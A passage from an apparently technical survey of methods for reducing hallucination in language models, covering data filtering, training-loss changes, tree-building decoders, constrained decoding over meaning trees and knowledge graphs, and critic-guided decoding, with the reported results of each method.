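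These results concern one model and answers of a few words. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) applied filtering to 3,468 ordinary chatbot examples with longer answers. A larger model split each reference answer into claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, then answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a right answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The larger model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or as refusals if too little was left.

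| Training data and test | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mixed topics | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Filtered, mixed topics | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Original, biographies | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Filtered, biographies | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

For biographies, these figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. The model mostly refused to answer about people for whom the ordinary model had hallucinated, so less correct information was lost than the number of refusals suggests. Training the model on its own unfiltered answers, an easier way to stay within its knowledge, did not help because those answers also contained false claims.

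Someone who wants to add facts can repeat each one in many wordings. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people and continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, with up to 50 rephrasings of each. After fine-tuning on questions about half of these people, the model correctly answered 44% to 65% of questions about the other half, depending on the attribute, so the method stores facts but not reliably. It may also damage older knowledge. The paper's comparisons start after this stage, so they don't measure its effect on what the model knew before.

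The risk remains when the training moves from fine-tuning to continued pretraining. When Dang and colleagues ran continued pretraining on bare questions and answers about unknown people, the harm grew with the number of weight updates. With few updates, training on unknown birth years reduced accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 13.0%.

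### Training down the wrong answers

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the red shoes of one brand appear in a corpus a thousand times as often as the blue shoes of another, a model can reduce its loss by linking "shoes are" to "red" and ignoring the brand. Their method therefore lowers the probability of the popular wrong answer while training the model on the right one.

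They first ask the model many questions of one type, such as "What is the capital of…?", and use beam search to collect its most probable answers. The 20 most frequent ones form a pool, and each training question gets five wrong answers from it. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PretrainRL}}=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{CT}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}$ is a preference-optimisation loss, which raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. $\mathcal L_{\text{CT}}$ is the ordinary log loss on the right answer, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure entities.

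| Model | Before training | Log loss only | Preference loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05% | 29.97% | 9.67% | 37.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32% | 38.53% | 13.08% | 48.61% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.66% | 13.40% | 15.68% | 50.16% |

The preference loss fails on its own because training can reduce it by making the wrong answer even less probable, without making the right one more probable. With both parts, the score of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 19.41% to 63.44%.

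These numbers measure memorisation, because Liu and colleagues trained the models on the whole PopQA set, repeated three times, and describe no separate test questions. The wrong answers seem to help a model memorise, since both Qwen models scored eight to ten points higher with them than with the log loss alone. Llama's score dropped with the log loss, which is hard to explain because the model was trained on the test questions.

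The experiments also don't settle Gekhman and colleagues' objection, because they don't track facts the model knew beforehand. On general tests, Qwen3-4B's score changed little on school and university subjects (52.4% to 52.0%) but fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score on school mathematics to under 1%. Liu and colleagues don't report these scores for the log loss alone, so something other than the wrong answers may have protected the model's other abilities.

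### New facts or unsupported answers

If the harm comes from a learned habit of answering without support, training on any unknown fact should cause it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against two others in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. One is that the model runs out of capacity, so the harm should grow with the number of new facts. The other is interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar entities.

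They first repeated the original experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

They then taught the model facts about invented entities. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a supposed city in Greece, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Each of those facts also trained the model to give an answer it had no basis for, so neither a general habit of guessing nor a lack of capacity can explain the forgetting. The model could still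 have learned to guess only when it sees a code.

A second experiment is harder to explain by habit. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy as a teacher. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_\theta\big)$$

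The KL term measures how far the two sets of token probabilities differ. This method, self-distillation, reduced the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2. The model still learned the unknown facts almost as well as before, so it had learned to answer thousands of questions without prior support. Updating only the attention layers also protected known facts (93.1% accuracy), but the model learned just 1% of the unknown ones.

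Dang and colleagues' results also point to interference. After the model had learned a task with unknown people, its accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Its attention to the person's name had weakened, so it relied more on the rest of the question. Training on known facts at the end, as a fifth of the data, restored most of the accuracy, while using the same examples in shuffled order restored less of it. The test facts were not among those final examples, so the earlier training had made them harder to retrieve rather than erased them.

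For facts the model already knows, the evidence favours interference over a habit of guessing. But these experiments hardly address questions whose answers the model never knew, where such a habit would matter most. On those questions, the training answers clearly affect behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers to "I don't know", and their model learned to decline. Becker and colleagues' model refused far more often after filtering, though some of that increase may come from the refusals that the rewriting added to the data, not from the removal of unknown claims.

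The two kinds of error need different remedies. Self-distillation protects old facts while a model learns new ones, but it does not teach the model to decline questions it cannot answer. Filtering and refusal training address invented answers, but they also lose some correct ones. Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where it limited the loss of known facts to 1.7 points from the peak, compared with 7.4 for standard fine-tuning. They measured this with short factual questions and did not count unsupported claims in the model's longer answers.

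## Decoders that build a syntax tree with the sentence

A decoder with the right facts can still combine them wrongly. *Joint Parsing and Generation for Abstractive Summarization* (Song, Lebanoff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an ordinary summariser. The source sentence says that ISIS has been using Abu Ghraib and other cases of Western abuse in its propaganda. The summary says that ISIS "is being used by the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria". Each short run of words in the summary reads well, but the sentence as a whole wrongly makes ISIS the thing being used.

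Their remedy is a decoder that writes the summary and its dependency tree together. A dependency tree connects each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "Holm founded Norvik", the head of both "Holm" and "Norvik" is "founded". If the decoder writes "Berg founded" and connects the two words, the summary means that Berg founded something. Song and colleagues reason that a decoder that represents these relations can learn to avoid words that would create a false one. FTSum also used a dependency parser, but to analyse the source rather than to build a tree for the summary.

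Tree decoders already existed for other tasks. *A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a translation system that alternates between a network that expands grammar rules and one that writes words. *Tree-Structured Neural Machine for Linguistics-Aware Sentence Generation* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2017) introduces X2TREE, which writes chatbot replies. X2TREE starts with the root of the dependency tree, usually the main verb, then generates each word's dependents, and puts the words in order at the end. Three annotators judged the grammar and relevance, but not the truth, of five replies to each of 300 posts from a Chinese microblog. They found 65.53% of X2TREE's replies grammatical and relevant, compared with 54.38% for the best system that wrote word by word. Over 99% of each system's replies were grammatical, so the gain was in relevance. Zhou and colleagues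 suggest that choosing the verb first keeps a reply on topic.

### Ten operations for a five-word sentence

Song and colleagues' decoder works from left to right. It keeps a stack of partial trees, which at first contains only an artificial root, and has three operations:

- GEN(w) writes the word w and puts it on top of the stack.
- REDUCE-L makes the top item the head of the item below it.
- REDUCE-R makes the item below the head of the top item.

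Either REDUCE operation merges the two items into one tree. The sentence is complete when a single tree remains. The table traces "a man escaped from prison", with each word's dependents in brackets after it.

| | Operation | Stack afterwards | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GEN(a) | ROOT, a | |
| 2 | GEN(man) | ROOT, a, man | |
| 3 | REDUCE-L | ROOT, man (a) | "a" depends on "man" |
| 4 | GEN(escaped) | ROOT, man (a), escaped | |
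| 5 | REDUCE-L | ROOT, escaped (man) | "man" depends on "escaped" |
| 6 | GEN(from) | ROOT, escaped (man), from | |
| 7 | GEN(prison) | ROOT, escaped (man), from, prison | |
| 8 | REDUCE-L | ROOT, escaped (man), prison (from) | "from" depends on "prison" |
| 9 | REDUCE-R | ROOT, escaped (man, prison) | "prison" depends on "escaped" |
| 10 | REDUCE-R | ROOT (escaped) | "escaped" depends on the root |

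Every word needs one GEN and one REDUCE, so a sentence of $n$ words takes $2n$ operations. The decoder writes "escaped" in operation 4 and connects "man" to it only in operation 5, so a relation's low probability cannot stop the decoder from writing the word that creates it. It can still affect the result through beam search, because a candidate whose next relation is improbable may lose its place in the beam to another.

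### Two decoders with one attention

Each tree on the stack has a vector. For a new word this is the word's embedding, and for a merged tree a composition function computes it from the vectors of the head and the dependent:

$$g_{\text{new}}=\tanh\!\big(W[g_{\text{head}};g_{\text{dependent}}]+b\big)$$

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which such functions learned to preserve mainly the head word's meaning.

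The tree decoder, a recurrent network, reads the vectors on the stack and ends with a state $h^{\mathcal T}_t$. A separate recurrent network, the sequential decoder, reads the words written so far and ends with a state $h^{y}_t$. After operation 5, the sequential decoder has read "a man escaped", while the tree decoder reads only two items, the root and the tree headed by "escaped". A REDUCE adds no word, so it doesn't change the sequential decoder's state.

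The two states together direct a single attention over the source. If $h^x_i$ is the encoder's vector for source word $i$, then

$$S_{t,i}=w^{\top}\tanh\!\big(W^d[h^{\mathcal T}_t;h^{y}_t]+W^e h^x_i\big),\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\mathrm{softmax}_i(S_t),\qquad c_t=\sum_i\alpha_{t,i}h^x_i$$

The model chooses an operation from $h^{\mathcal T}_t$, the context $c_t$ and a summary of past operations. It chooses a word from $h^{y}_t$, $h^{\mathcal T}_t$ and $c_t$, so the tree also influences the wording. The probability of the whole series of operations is

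$$P(y^{\mathcal T}\mid x)=\prod_t P(o_t\mid y^{\mathcal T}_{<t},x)\;P(w_t\mid y^{\mathcal T}_{<t},x)^{\mathbb 1[o_t=\text{GEN}]}$$

The exponent is 1 for GEN and 0 otherwise, so the word's probability counts only when the decoder writes a word. If the model gives GEN a probability of 0.8 at operation 4 and "escaped" a probability of 0.5, the step contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Training adds the two losses, here about 0.22 for the operation and 0.69 for the word.

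Like KGPT, the model can copy a word from its input instead of choosing one from its vocabulary, which contains only the 10,000 most frequent words. The model would have to copy a rare name such as "Norvik". If the probability of copying is 0.7 and 60% of the attention is on "Norvik", the name's probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

No dataset had both summaries and hand-made trees, so Song and colleagues parsed the reference summaries automatically with the Stanford parser. The loss is still the ordinary log loss, computed on each reference summary and its tree.

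### Two baselines, two conclusions

Song and colleagues compared the full model with both a version that lacks the tree decoder and a pointer-generator, an established recurrent summariser that can also copy words. They used four datasets with one-sentence outputs. Gigaword and Newsroom have headline-like summaries of a single news sentence, and CNN/DM-R pairs each summary sentence from CNN/DailyMail with the most similar sentence in its article. WebMerge involves merging an average of 4.4 short sentences into one. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores.

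| Dataset | Words per summary | Without tree decoder | Pointer-generator | With tree decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 8.4 | 17.10 | – | 18.85 |
| Newsroom | 10.2 | 17.70 | 19.56 | 20.89 |
| CNN/DM-R | 13.9 | 29.82 | 33.16 | 34.38 |
| WebMerge | 31.4 | 12.09 | 23.89 | 29.58 |

The tree decoder helped on all four, and its Gigaword score was also above 17.76, the best earlier result that Song and colleagues list. But ROUGE is a weak measure of hallucination, so the human test on WebMerge matters more.

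Each WebMerge example comes with one to seven triples that state its content. For 100 examples, five crowd workers judged whether an output conveyed the meaning of a given triple and whether it conveyed anything not in the triples. They also ranked the four versions of each sentence for grammar.

| System | Meaning preserved | Nothing added | First or second for grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100% | 100% | 89.0% |
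| With tree decoder | 46.8% | 53.4% | 55.1% |
| Pointer-generator | 38.5% | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| Without tree decoder | 15.8% | 12.7% | 32.2% |

The perfect human scores are not a finding, because Song and colleagues used the answers about human-written sentences to filter out careless judges.

The tree decoder nearly halved hallucination relative to the version without it, cutting the share of outputs with added content from 87.3% to 46.6%. This was only slightly lower than the pointer-generator's 49.2%.

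This ablation disables more than the tree, so it is a less clean test than removing one component normally is. The reduced model still has to choose between GEN and REDUCE, but without the stack or a record of past operations. If it follows the published equations exactly, its remaining inputs do not change during a REDUCE, so after it generates "escaped", they are the same whether or not it has already attached "man". Longer sentences involve more such decisions, which would explain why this version trails the pointer-generator by 1.9 ROUGE-2 points on Newsroom, 3.3 on CNN/DM-R and 11.8 on WebMerge.

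The pointer-generator is the better baseline for deciding whether to use a tree decoder, because it is a working summariser without one. Compared with it, the tree decoder clearly improved grammar. It also raised preserved meaning by a substantial 8.3 points, but that score measures coverage rather than added content. Added content differed by only 2.6 points, which chance could easily produce with at most 500 verdicts per system. The significance test that Song and colleagues report is for the grammar ranking.

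### A correct tree for a false sentence

The Norvik example shows why better grammar need not bring better facts. The source states that Anna Berg joined in 2019 and that Holm left in 2021. Suppose the decoder writes "Anna Berg left in 2021". The source doesn't support this sentence, but its tree is correct. The decoder uses the same ten operations, in the same order, as for "a man escaped from prison" and the true sentence "Lars Holm left in 2021", with only the words changed.

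In the false sentence, operation 5 connects "Berg" to "left". This makes the claim explicit inside the model, but no step compares it with the source, which the encoder reads as a plain series of words. To write the right name, the decoder has to learn through attention that Holm left, and a decoder without a tree needs the same information. To exclude the false sentence, the system would have to match its tree to a structure that represents the meaning of the input.

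An extrinsic hallucination is no harder to parse than supported text. If a reference contains "Norvik, a software firm" without support in the source, the parser still gives the phrase a correct tree, and training rewards the model for producing both the phrase and the tree.

The relations are also unlabelled, so the tree does not mark which dependent is the subject and which is the object. In the ISIS example, a dependency connects "ISIS" to a form of "use" in both the source and the false summary, but the summary gets the role of ISIS wrong.

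Song and colleagues provide some evidence that the tree preserves relations. They parsed the sources and the summaries, and counted a relation as preserved if the same two words were connected in both. On CNN/DM-R, the full model reached an F1 score of 56.7%, higher than either baseline. Copying longer stretches of the source would also raise this score, and the experiment did not control for copying.

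The system writes only one sentence at a time, so its tree cannot represent relations between sentences. Its recurrent networks are small, with 256-dimensional states, and were not pretrained. Earlier experiments with fact graphs showed that pretraining can provide much of the benefit of an added structure, but Song and colleagues did not test a tree decoder on a pretrained model.

The trees may contain parsing errors. Zhou and colleagues argue that this matters little if the errors follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern and the final word order may still be right. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026), which adds parse trees to existing language models, found that tree quality mattered more. Trees from a weaker parser lowered both grammar scores and general benchmark scores, and scrambled trees lowered them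 further.

### Syntax trees in transformers

Transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, can build trees in much the same way. *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) uses nearly the same three operations as Song and colleagues but replaces the recurrent networks with a transformer whose attention is restricted. To choose the next operation, the model may attend only to items on the stack. To connect two words, it attends only to those two, and afterwards it can attend to them only through their combined vector. The 252-million-parameter model scored 83.9 on a set of grammar tests, compared with 76.6 for an ordinary transformer, and the two predicted text about equally well. The model generates sentences without a source text, so the experiments could not test faithfulness.

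Other systems use constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. In *Explicit Syntactic Guidance for Neural Text Generation*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) built an encoder-decoder that starts with an outline, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and fills it in level by level. On Chinese-to-English translation, it raised the average BLEU score from 48.7 to 50.2. They think the method might help reduce hallucination, but only if it also accounts for semantics and pragmatics.

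*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compared tree-building models with ordinary GPT-2 on XSum summaries. GPT-2 scored 7.67 on ROUGE-2, and a version that wrote the tree as brackets among the words scored 9.47. However, the tree models also received parses of the article, so they may have improved at reading rather than at writing. Hiding the contents of finished phrases, as the dependency model does, lowered ROUGE-2, in one design from 9.40 to 7.31, possibly because the model could no longer attend directly to details such as names.

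*Does Traversal Order Matter?* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) changed the order in which the model writes the tree, so that it outlines each phrase before expanding the phrases within it. This raised ROUGE-2 on XSum slightly, from 10.35 to 10.47 in one comparison.

*GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra operations by predicting dependencies as it writes and using them to adjust its attention, so the text stays the same length. It generated 43.0 tokens per second, against 52.6 for an ordinary transformer and 24.4 for the dependency model of Zhao, Lou and Tu. Because it adds no new tokens, it can also start from a pretrained model. A version based on GPT-2 improved from 64.1 to 65.3 on a test of whether one text follows from another. That skill is relevant to faithfulness, but the test involves classifying texts rather than writing them.

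None of these transformer studies reports a hallucination rate among its main results. They measure grammar, text prediction, benchmark accuracy, speed or overlap with references. On XSum, a higher ROUGE score may even reflect closer imitation of unsupported details, since most of the reference summaries contain some.

The advantage of trees may also shrink in larger models. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters. Writing a tree gives a model more steps in which to compute, so the study added a control that earlier studies lacked, in which models were trained with meaningless pause tokens between the words. At 1 billion parameters, the best tree model averaged 55.88% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 55.80% for the model with two pauses per word and 53.20% for the ordinary model. The tree models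 kept an advantage only on grammar tests.

On XSum, where the largest models had 500 million parameters, the average ROUGE score was 23.59 with trees, 23.38 with two pauses and 23.11 with neither. The pauses alone, without any syntax, therefore produced more than half of the gain. Song and colleagues' decoder also takes two steps per word, and the only baseline with the same extra steps is the version that could not track its own tree.

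## Decoding restricted to the facts in the input

Constrained decoding can add the comparison with the input that a syntax-tree decoder lacks. Before each step, a program works out the set $A$ of tokens that could still lead to an output with the required structure, and gives every other token a probability of zero:

$$P^{c}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)=\begin{cases}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)&\text{if }y_t\in A(y_{<t})\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

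To sample from the allowed tokens, the system rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The model's weights stay the same, and the model still determines which allowed token is most probable. Programmers often use this technique to make a model write valid code. To prevent hallucination, the structure has to represent facts instead of grammar.

### Matching a meaning tree

In *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019) worked on assistants that answer questions about weather and restaurants. The input is a tree of everything the reply should express. Its lowest level holds arguments, such as a date or a temperature. Above them are dialogue acts, such as informing or recommending, and then relations, such as contrast. A small recurrent encoder-decoder reads this tree and writes a reply with labelled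 brackets around its parts.

With invented labels, a tree for two of the Norvik triples could be:

- JOIN
  - FOUNDED: person (Lars Holm), company (Norvik)
  - LEFT: person (Lars Holm), year (2021)

A correct output is then:

`[JOIN [FOUNDED [person Lars Holm] founded [company Norvik]] [LEFT and left in [year 2021]]]`

The program checks only the brackets. It accepts an opening bracket if the bracket's label is directly under the current label in the input tree and the output has not yet used it there. It accepts a closing bracket once the output has covered everything under the current label. If two parts of the tree have the same value, one mention can cover both.

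| Output so far ends with | Next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [FOUNDED | [year | Rejected, because the year belongs under LEFT |
| [person Lars Holm] founded | ] | Rejected, because the company is missing |
| [company Norvik] | [company | Rejected, because the company has already appeared |
| and left in [year 2021] | ] | Accepted, because the first mention of Holm covers the person |
| [company Norvik] | , a software firm | Accepted, because there is no bracket to check |

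A rejected candidate drops out of the beam search, which leaves room for others.

The last row shows a loophole. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the model occasionally bypassed the check by adding content without its label, especially when the input was unusual. The check also ignores the words inside a bracket, so it would accept "[person Anna Berg]". The system protects most names and numbers separately, by having the model write placeholders instead of the actual values.

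The method was tested on a set of weather replies built for the study and on E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions. The flat version receives the same arguments in a plain list. The hard cases include contrasts and, for weather, justifications and new combinations of arguments.

| Measure | Flat | Tree | Tree with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, output tree matches input | – | 94.86% | 99.25% |
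| Restaurants, judged correct | 63.85% | 83.85% | 85.89% |
| Restaurants, hard cases judged correct | 30.87% | 54.35% | 66.09% |
| Weather, output tree matches input | – | 92.50% | 96.92% |
| Weather, judged correct | 77.09% | 87.61% | 91.82% |
| Weather, hard cases judged correct | 79.04% | 85.97% | 93.44% |
| Weather, judged grammatical | 98.77% | 95.26% | 95.30% |

Most of the overall gain in correctness came from the trees rather than the decoding constraint, which added 2.0 points on restaurants and 4.2 on weather, with larger gains on the hard cases. An output also counted as incorrect if it left out information or a contrast, so these figures do not measure hallucination alone.

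A simpler method achieved almost two thirds of the constraint's improvement in tree accuracy. Balakrishnan and colleagues let the model write freely, then picked the candidate whose tree best matched the input. Tree accuracy reached 97.6% on restaurants and 95.4% on weather.

For about 1.5% of the weather inputs, the constrained model produced no valid reply, usually because it got stuck repeating words, as in "will be be be". The scores exclude these inputs for every model. Even if they counted as failures for the constrained model and successes for the unconstrained one, the constrained model would still lead by about 2.6 points in correctness. Apart from these failures, the constraint did not make the replies less fluent. Grammaticality on weather dropped when the model had to write trees, with or without the constraint.

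### Following paths in a knowledge graph

A meaning tree requires someone to decide in advance exactly what the text will say. In question answering, the graph contains far more facts than the answer needs, so the constraint has to let the model choose among them. A prefix tree allows this choice while limiting the model to permitted texts. Texts with the same beginning share a branch, and the model may only continue along a branch. According to *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), the system GENRE used a prefix tree in 2021 to make an encoder-decoder produce only valid entity names.

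Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, extended the idea from names to paths of connected triples. Take the question "Who founded the company that Anna Berg joined?" A program starts at Anna Berg and collects every path of up to two triples. If the graph also contains the reversed triple (Norvik, founded by, Lars Holm), the paths are:

- Anna Berg → joined → Norvik
- Anna Berg → joined → Norvik → founded by → Lars Holm

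The program splits these texts into tokens and builds the prefix tree. After "founded by →", only "Lars" continues a permitted path, so "Anna" has a probability of zero. For a question $q$, a path $w$ and an answer $a$, the method computes

$$P(a,w\mid q)=P(a\mid q,w)\prod_{i}P(w_i\mid q,w_{<i})\,C(w_i\mid w_{<i})$$

where $C$ is 1 if the tokens so far begin a permitted path and 0 otherwise. The factor for the answer, $P(a\mid q,w)$, has no constraint. In the full system, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes ten paths, each with a possible answer. A general model then reads them and writes the final answer, again without a constraint.

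Luo and colleagues tested the system on WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), two sets of questions about the knowledge graph Freebase. With GPT-4o-mini as the general model, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.2% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions. The best earlier results they list were 90.7% and 69.5%.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as zero hallucination, meaning that every generated path exists in the graph, which the constraint guarantees. When they removed the constraint, the share of CWQ questions answered correctly hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that existed. In one WebQSP example, the unconstrained model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then correctly answered that he was from Mobile. The constraint made the stated reasoning more reliable on both datasets, but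 it made the answers more accurate only on WebQSP.

The constraint also needs a model that can pick relevant paths, because valid but irrelevant ones were worse than none in one comparison. When an untuned Llama model wrote the paths, the system answered 28% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 93% after fine-tuning. ChatGPT, which wrote the final answers, scored 59% without any graph.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, avoid fine-tuning by putting the question's graph in the prompt and constraining the model's output one triple at a time. The first triple must contain an entity from the question, and each later one must contain an entity already reached. Between triples the model reasons freely. Without the constraint, 11% to 20% of the triples that three models wrote broke these rules. The constraint eliminated these violations and raised accuracy by 0.5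 to 3.4 points, depending on the model and test.

The later paper *To Know is to Construct* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent's memory. It uses a prefix tree to restrict the agent to looking up memories that exist, and expands the tree as the agent encounters new concepts. But systems can reach high accuracy on WebQSP and CWQ without masking tokens. In *Foresight-over-Graph*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a scorer to choose triples and give the best ones to a language model. With GPT-4o-mini, their system scored 88.7% on WebQSP, lower than Luo and colleagues' system, and 82.3% on CWQ, much higher than Luo and colleagues' system. It searches up to three triples deep rather than two, which may account for part of the gain on CWQ.

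### Valid paths and missing facts

A path can exist in the graph and still not answer the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, Luo and colleagues' system followed a valid path about her government office and answered "Queensland" instead of the correct district, South Brisbane. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists methods with further checks. OntGQA requires compatible types of entities and relations, and Conformal Path Reasoning uses statistical calibration to select a set of paths. According to the survey, a path can pass such checks and still not match the intended question. Constraints also cannot detect false triples.

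The system can also answer wrongly when the graph lacks the fact it needs. Asked who plays Ken Barlow in *Coronation Street*, it answered "Ken Barlow" because the graph did not contain the actor. Li and colleagues excluded test questions whose answers were missing from the graph, because they had found that the models otherwise fell back on their own knowledge. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how the models perform on incomplete graphs.

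One response is to use a much larger graph and let the model decline to answer. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) puts 800 million facts from Wikidata into one prefix tree, which takes up 95 GB on disk. The model reasons freely until it writes the command "Fact:", after which it can only write a fact from the tree. It is instructed to reply "I don't know" if it finds no support for an answer. Looking up the permitted tokens added 1.3% to the generation time with a small model on an old graphics processor. The percentage would be higher on faster hardware.

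The table compares Llama 3.3 70B with and without the constraint, using the same prompt. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and precision. The model did not answer the remaining questions.

| Test | Free: right | Free: wrong | Constrained: right | Constrained: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.5% | 35.5% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| Bank's private data | 18.3% | 61.2% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
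| Mintaka | 82.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% | 5.0% |
| WebQSP | 80.5% | 17.5% | 63.5% | 11.0% |

Wrong answers became rarer on all four tests. But on Mintaka and WebQSP, the model could already answer most questions from memory, and the constraint eliminated more right answers than wrong ones. Pozzi and colleagues attribute some failures to counting questions, such as how many films a director has made. To answer these, the model has to list every relevant fact and recognise when the list is complete. The judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, so the model graded its own answers here.

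### How masking distorts the model's choices

Removing tokens one step at a time can also change the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Suppose a model has to write a triple that starts with Lars Holm, and the graph allows only "left → Norvik" and "founded → Norvik". The model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "founded" 0.4. After "left", it gives almost all the probability to another company and only 0.01 to Norvik. After "founded", it gives Norvik 0.9. The complete triples have probabilities of 0.006 and 0.36, so "founded" should appear in 98% of valid outputs. But a system that samples under the mask picks "left" 60% of the time, and then has to write "Norvik" because nothing else is allowed.

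*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 five-bit strings that begin with 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each of the 17 valid strings should come up equally often. Under the mask, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the rest must then be zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

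The exact remedy is to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a valid output. In the Norvik example, these chances are 0.01 for "left" and 0.9 for "founded", and multiplying by them restores the correct proportions. For real models, calculating the chance usually requires too much computation. One method, ASAp, estimates it from repeated samples, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that it can need thousands of them. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict the chance from the grammar checker's state. On 14 grammars, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, at about the same speed. On one of four database queries, it made the distribution worse. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself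 under the mask, with rewards for complete outputs.

These experiments concern formal languages and do not measure hallucination. The distortion may matter less for graph paths when the system uses beam search. If the system keeps both Norvik triples and compares them by their original probabilities, as in Luo and colleagues' formula, it chooses "founded". It can still choose the other triple if the beam is too narrow or if it rescales the probabilities after each step.

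Masking can also force the model to split words into unusual tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can significantly lower accuracy. Luo and colleagues reduce the risk by building the prefix tree with the model's own tokeniser.

### Weighting tokens with a critic

All these constraints need a structure that a program can check exactly, and ordinary sentences do not have one. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, therefore use a classifier, the critic, to estimate whether the text so far matches the input. If $c$ stands for a match, Bayes' rule gives

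$$P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x,c)=\frac{P(c\mid y_{\le i},x)\,P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{P(c\mid y_{<i},x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the system can ignore it. In practice, it adds the logarithms and gives the critic a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{score}(y_i)=\lambda\ln P(c\mid y_{\le i},x)+\ln P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$$

This resembles the correction for masking, but it uses a learned estimate of support instead of the chance of valid grammar. Suppose the text so far is "Anna Berg joined Norvik in", and the model gives "2021" a probability of 0.5 and "2019" 0.4. The critic, which also takes the triples as input, estimates a 0.1 chance of a match for "2021" and 0.9 for "2019". With $\lambda=0.25$, the weighted values are $0.5\times0.1^{0.25}=0.28$ and $0.4\times0.9^{0.25}=0.39$, so the system outputs "2019". Unlike the bracket check, the critic evaluates the words themselves,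 so it can lower the score of "a software firm" even without a label.

To save time, the critic checks only the five most probable tokens at each step. The critic's weight increases gradually over the first five tokens, because it is unreliable on very short texts. The generator is an ordinary fine-tuned BART whose weights do not change.

The critic's positive examples are the beginnings of reference texts. Lango and Dušek tried five kinds of negative examples, shown here for a reference that says the ship A-Rosa Luna "is powered by" a certain engine and is 125.8 metres long. Five annotators marked major hallucinations (unsupported facts) in descriptions of 100 WebNLG inputs. The last column is an automatic entailment score for the whole test set.

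| Negative examples | Example | Major hallucinations | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no critic) | – | 40% | 0.841 |
| Random last word | The A-Rosa operated | 30% | 0.855 |
| Random word or sentence, with the text after it | The A-Rosa operated is | 29% | 0.868 |
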